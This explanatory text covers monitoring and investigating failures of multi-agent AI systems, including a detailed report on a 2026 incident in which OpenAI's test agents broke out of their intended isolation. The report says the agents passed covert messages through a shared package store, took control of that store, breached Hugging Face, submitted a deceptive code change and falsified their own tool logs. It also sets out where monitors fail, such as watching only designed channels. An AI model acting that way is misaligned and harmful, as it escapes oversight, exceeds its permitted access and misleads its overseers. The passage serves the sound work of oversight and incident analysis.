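An assessor has no sensible way to choose a probability for some failures, such as those a supplier's future agent might cause. The assessor can still write a scenario that describes what might happen, what damage it would do and which control would stop it.

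The retailer can then calculate how likely the scenario must be for the control to be worth paying for. If the scenario would cost $20,000 and a spending limit that prevents it costs $200 a month in delayed orders, the limit is worth it if the chance of the scenario is above 1% a month. The managers may be unable to say whether the chance is 2% or 10%, but they may well agree that it is more than 1%.

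## Monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents

A spending limit caps the damage from a bad order, but it doesn't show how often the agents place one. After launch, the retailer has no correct answers to check the agents' orders against, so it has to watch for signs of trouble while the agents work and then look for failures that gave no such signs.

### What software can watch

| Signal | Example of an alarm in the shop | What it tends to miss |
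|---|---|---|
| Error codes | The delivery lookup returns an error | Runs that finish normally with a wrong result |
| Repeated steps | The ordering agent requests the same forecast five times | Agents that settle on a bad plan at once |
| Cost | A run uses more tokens than 99% of past runs | Cheap mistakes, such as a misread chart |
| Handoff checks | The forecast arrives without the price it assumes | A complete form with a wrong number in it |
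| Judge scores | An LLM judge finds that the order doesn't fit the forecast | Errors that the judge shares with the agents |
| Sampled human review | A buyer reads 20 runs a week and finds a bad order | Most rare failures, because few runs get read |

Error codes are the easiest signal to monitor, but few of the failures in *MAESTRO* triggered one. An alarm for every mistake would flag too many successful runs, since nearly all the successful debates that Pitre and colleagues examined contained at least one error. Their early-warning model uses signs such as disagreement, changed answers and stated confidence, without analyzing the text of the messages.

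Alarm thresholds also have to suit the number of runs. A cost alarm set at the 99th percentile of normal runs goes off in about 1% of them. That is one false alarm every five days for a company with 20 runs a day, but 100 a day for one with 10,000, whose staff would probably soon stop reading them.

### A detector that learns from past failures

In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a detector for systems that do the same kind of work every day and tend to fail in the same ways. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 95% of the failures they examined in RCLAgent, a system that looks for the causes of faults in other software. Neither kind occurred in the two coding systems they also studied.

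After each step, EAGER turns the agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers and compares it with stored reasoning from past failures. If the match is close, EAGER raises an alarm and makes the agent reconsider. When all the agents have finished, it compares the whole trace in the same way. Standard text-comparison models were bad at recognising similar traces, so EAGER uses a model trained on traces from reworded versions of the same question.

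The preliminary results are F1 scores for detection of 74%, 86% and 80% on the three systems, with an average delay of 4.6 to 5.2 seconds. (One of the three, SWE-Agent, is a single agent.) F1 combines recall $R$ and precision $P$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The paper doesn't report precision and recall separately, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An F1 of 74% is possible with any recall from 58% to 100%, and an F1 of 86% with any recall from 76% to 100%.

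Like an LLM judge, a failure detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones when failures are rare. If half the runs in a test set fail, a detector that catches 86% of failures and wrongly flags 14% of good runs has an F1 of 86%. If only 2% of live runs fail, the same detector will raise about 17 correct alarms and 137 false ones in 1,000 runs.

In the shop's trace, the ordering agent placed its order at 09:00:27, and the order was complete at 09:00:29. A detector that started with the order and took five seconds would raise the alarm at about 09:00:32, too late to stop the order but three seconds before the price rise. To stop both, the software would have to hold each order until the check finished.

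EAGER also has no earlier examples to compare a new kind of failure with. Even on familiar failures, its alarms helped only modestly. Letting RCLAgent reconsider after an alarm raised the accuracy of its top-ranked answer from 28.5% to 30.2%.

### How many failures does a monitor miss?

The alarms can't show how many failures they miss. To estimate that number, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs, as they do to check an LLM judge.

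Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a month. Its monitor flags 200, and reviewers confirm that 60 of these are failures. They also read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged runs and find failures in three, or 1%. At that rate, the monitor probably missed about 98 failures and caught 60 of 158, or 38%.

This estimate is very rough. With three failures in 300, the share of failures among unflagged runs could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%, which puts the detection rate between 17% and 75%. If the company reads 300 runs every month and keeps finding failures at the same rate, a year of reviews narrows the detection rate to between 31% and 47%, as long as the agents and the monitor stay the same. Even if the first month's review had found no failures, up to 98 missed failures would still have been plausible by the rule of three.

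Reviewers can read a larger share of the risky runs than of the others if they estimate the missed failures separately for each group. Suppose 800 of the unflagged runs took place during surges in demand and the other 9,000 did not. Reviewers read 150 runs from each group, and all three failures they find are in the surge runs. They would then estimate 16 missed failures, which is 2% of 800. Treating the 300 runs as one random sample would give an estimate of 98, which is 1% of all 9,800 unflagged runs.

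#### Planting known errors

A company can also plant errors and count how many the monitor catches. In live use, the safest way is to copy recorded traces, insert an error into each copy and mix the copies with the real traces sent to the monitor. This way, no false order reaches a supplier. The company has to remove the copies before it counts real failures.

If a monitor flags 30 of 50 planted errors, its detection rate is about 60%. If it also caught 60 real failures at that rate, there were about 100 in total, and it missed about 40.

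Random review gave an estimate of 98. For a single month, the two estimates are compatible because the review is so imprecise. But if a year of reviews still gives a detection rate near 38%, the planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. People tend to plant errors they can describe, such as a missing price, and may never think of two agents acting on the same forecast at once.

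Planted errors can also test the reviewers. If they notice only 80% of the errors planted in unflagged runs, the three failures they found probably mean there were nearly four.

Reid and colleagues credit ten people with advice on industry practice for their 2026 report. Such advice can show that some companies follow these practices, but not what share do.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

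In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but they left one another messages in a store of software packages they could all access.

OpenAI had designed no channel between these agents, so a monitor limited to designed channels would have recorded none of the tens of thousands of messages they exchanged. Detecting such an exchange requires monitoring everything the agents share, including storage, accounts and tools not intended for communication.

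OpenAI did receive warnings. The company's technical report on the incident, by OpenAI, describes these:

| Date | What staff or software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a board in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
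| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of the overloaded package store | Staff found that agents had taken control of the store, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The breach took place between 11 and 13 July, after the first three of these signs. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered.

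A detection rate based only on alarms would therefore make OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. A more useful measure is the time from the first visible sign to an effective response, which was about eight weeks, from the team's observation in late May to the shutdown on 20 July.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when the tests continued by default. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, because work stops whenever staff can't quickly rule one out.

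OpenAI also claims its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. A better test would also apply the monitor to thousands of ordinary runs and to incidents its developers hadn't seen.

### How investigators counted the agents

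Two people from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

The figure of roughly 1,200 agents comes from a text search. OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address and found it in 1,196 of them. The search would miss any agent that communicated only through other channels.

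Counting the messages was harder because the agents had split large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The package store contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz", the agents' usual mark for a message. Software reassembled the pieces into about 6,000 files. METR's main text gives a count of about 63,000 for the other messages, while the categories in its appendix add up to about 70,700. A count based on what agents read and wrote in the transcripts gave about 110,000, but METR thinks this includes many messages that agents tried and failed to post. "Over 70,000 messages and files" is a reasonable summary, but its second digit is unreliable.

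GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, produced the figure of about 700 participants in the attack by searching every transcript for actions against Hugging Face or clear preparation for them. METR does not report the search's recall or specificity, but errors probably wouldn't change the figure much because participation was so common. If the model found 90% of the participants and wrongly counted 5% of the others, the true number would be about 750. If it found 95% and wrongly counted 10%, the true number would be about 680.

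The share of agents that took part depends much more on the comparison group. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The 700 participants were about 58% of all the agents that used the board, but at most 3.5% of the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands. OpenAI has withheld the exact number, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per run.

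#### Checking for missing transcripts

The investigators' first large set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the first set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

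OpenAI then provided the larger set of 1,196 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, but could not identify an author for the last one. METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. One miss in 100 gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the share of messages with no identifiable author, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" but hardly "well over 95%".

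This check follows the same principle as reading unflagged runs. Without it, the investigators would have based their conclusions on less than a third of the activity.

### Reading more than people can read

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

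The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones and wrote summaries. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could but didn't have time to read all the results.

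The agents' analysis contained errors that took a while to find. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, submitted under a harmless-sounding label, without making clear that it was deceptive.

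GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Using it for the analysis raises the same problem as using any judge that shares a model with the agents, and adds the risk that it might conceal what those agents did. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected any.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when a tool gave an agent the real time. When they tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Most of the hidden times were close to other known times, so errors elsewhere could be larger. The estimates are accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents changed direction, but they may not show which of two agents acted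 first.

### What the investigation could not establish

Assessors normally check an agent's account of its work against the tool log. In at least 96 of these transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified part of that log so that it showed a false command or result. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. METR found no sign of larger falsification, but skilful falsification might not be detectable from the transcript. The best protection is a second log that the agents can't reach, such as one kept by the service that receives their requests.

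The first search for deception missed all of these falsified results, which the investigators found in follow-up work. They then added a search for tampering, but it still missed at least one case they knew about. Searching for specific behaviours is a poor way to discover ones that nobody has identified yet.

Other gaps remain:

- Agents also exchanged files and messages outside the main board. METR thinks this was a small minority of the communication but did not measure it precisely.
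- Many transcripts lack some activity, because they end too early or because a reset wiped part of the record. The set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.
- A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why.
- The agents reached some results together that they probably could not have reached alone, but METR found it hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

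The investigators also couldn't replay runs to test what had caused the behaviour, because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model after the incident.

OpenAI's own analysis offers a strong clue about the cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some are probably impossible. These tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. Because hard tasks and long runs tend to go together, these figures can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also found signs that training had rewarded unauthorised communication, but METR's investigation did not cover training.

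According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would trace the behaviour back through training and assess whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

### Why incident databases can't provide failure rates

Public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, and it is tempting to use them to estimate how often multi-agent systems fail. The number of reports in a year is roughly

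$$I = N\,\theta\,r$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $\theta$ the share that fail and $r$ the chance that a failure becomes a public report. A database supplies only $I$. If reports rise from 12 to 24, the agents may be failing twice as often, companies may be running them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested. If companies ran ten times as many agents and $r$ stayed the same, a doubling of reports would mean that the failure rate had fallen by 80%.

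The value of $r$ also varies by kind of failure. Databases mostly contain harms that someone outside the company noticed. The OpenAI agents' messages in May and the alarm on 27 June were failures the company found internally, and they became public only because of what happened to Hugging Face. If the shop's agents order 300 unwanted consoles, the retailer will probably absorb the loss and tell nobody.

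The number of incidents depends on what counts as a separate incident. The Hugging Face breach could be one incident, two if the earlier takeover of the package store counts separately, or 700 if each participating agent does. If a database lists the breach once, it has the same weight as an incident in which a chatbot promised one customer a refund.

An assessor can still use a database to find scenarios to test. The Hugging Face case, for example, is a good reason to test whether supposedly isolated agents can find one another through shared storage, even if this is rare. Calculating a failure rate from such tests would require companies to report how many runs they had and how they looked for failures, including for periods when they found none.

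### When nobody holds the whole trace

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence, and neither could have completed its record alone. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored in an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the same storage account and one of OpenAI's server names had appeared in its own investigation. These shared identifiers connected the two companies' records.

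This will matter for ordinary business too as more agents deal with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much common governance the agents have:

| Who governs the agents | Example for the shop | What the retailer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Its own forecasting, ordering and pricing agents | The whole run, if it keeps full records |
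| Several organisations under agreed rules | The ordering agent buys through a shared marketplace | Its own side, and whatever the rules require others to disclose |
| No common authority | An unknown agent answers the shop's emails | Its own side only, perhaps without knowing that the other side is an agent |

In the last two situations, both companies' monitors can show success when the deal has failed. For example, the ordering agent records an agreement for 300 consoles at $90, while the supplier's agent records an agreement for 30. Each run ends normally and passes its own company's checks, and the mismatch appears only when the delivery arrives.

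Replaying the run is difficult too. The retailer can restart its own agent, but it needs the supplier's agent, or a good imitation of it, to find out how the conversation would have continued. If the supplier has since changed its model, the retailer may not be able to replay the run even with the supplier's full cooperation.

The companies could measure some of these failures without showing each other their agents' instructions. Each would store a shared order number with the quantity, price and delivery date that its agent recorded. Every month, they would compare a random sample of 100 orders. If two of the 100 don't match, the mismatch rate is about 2%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 7%. The comparison would not explain the mismatches and would miss any order where both agents recorded the same wrong quantity.
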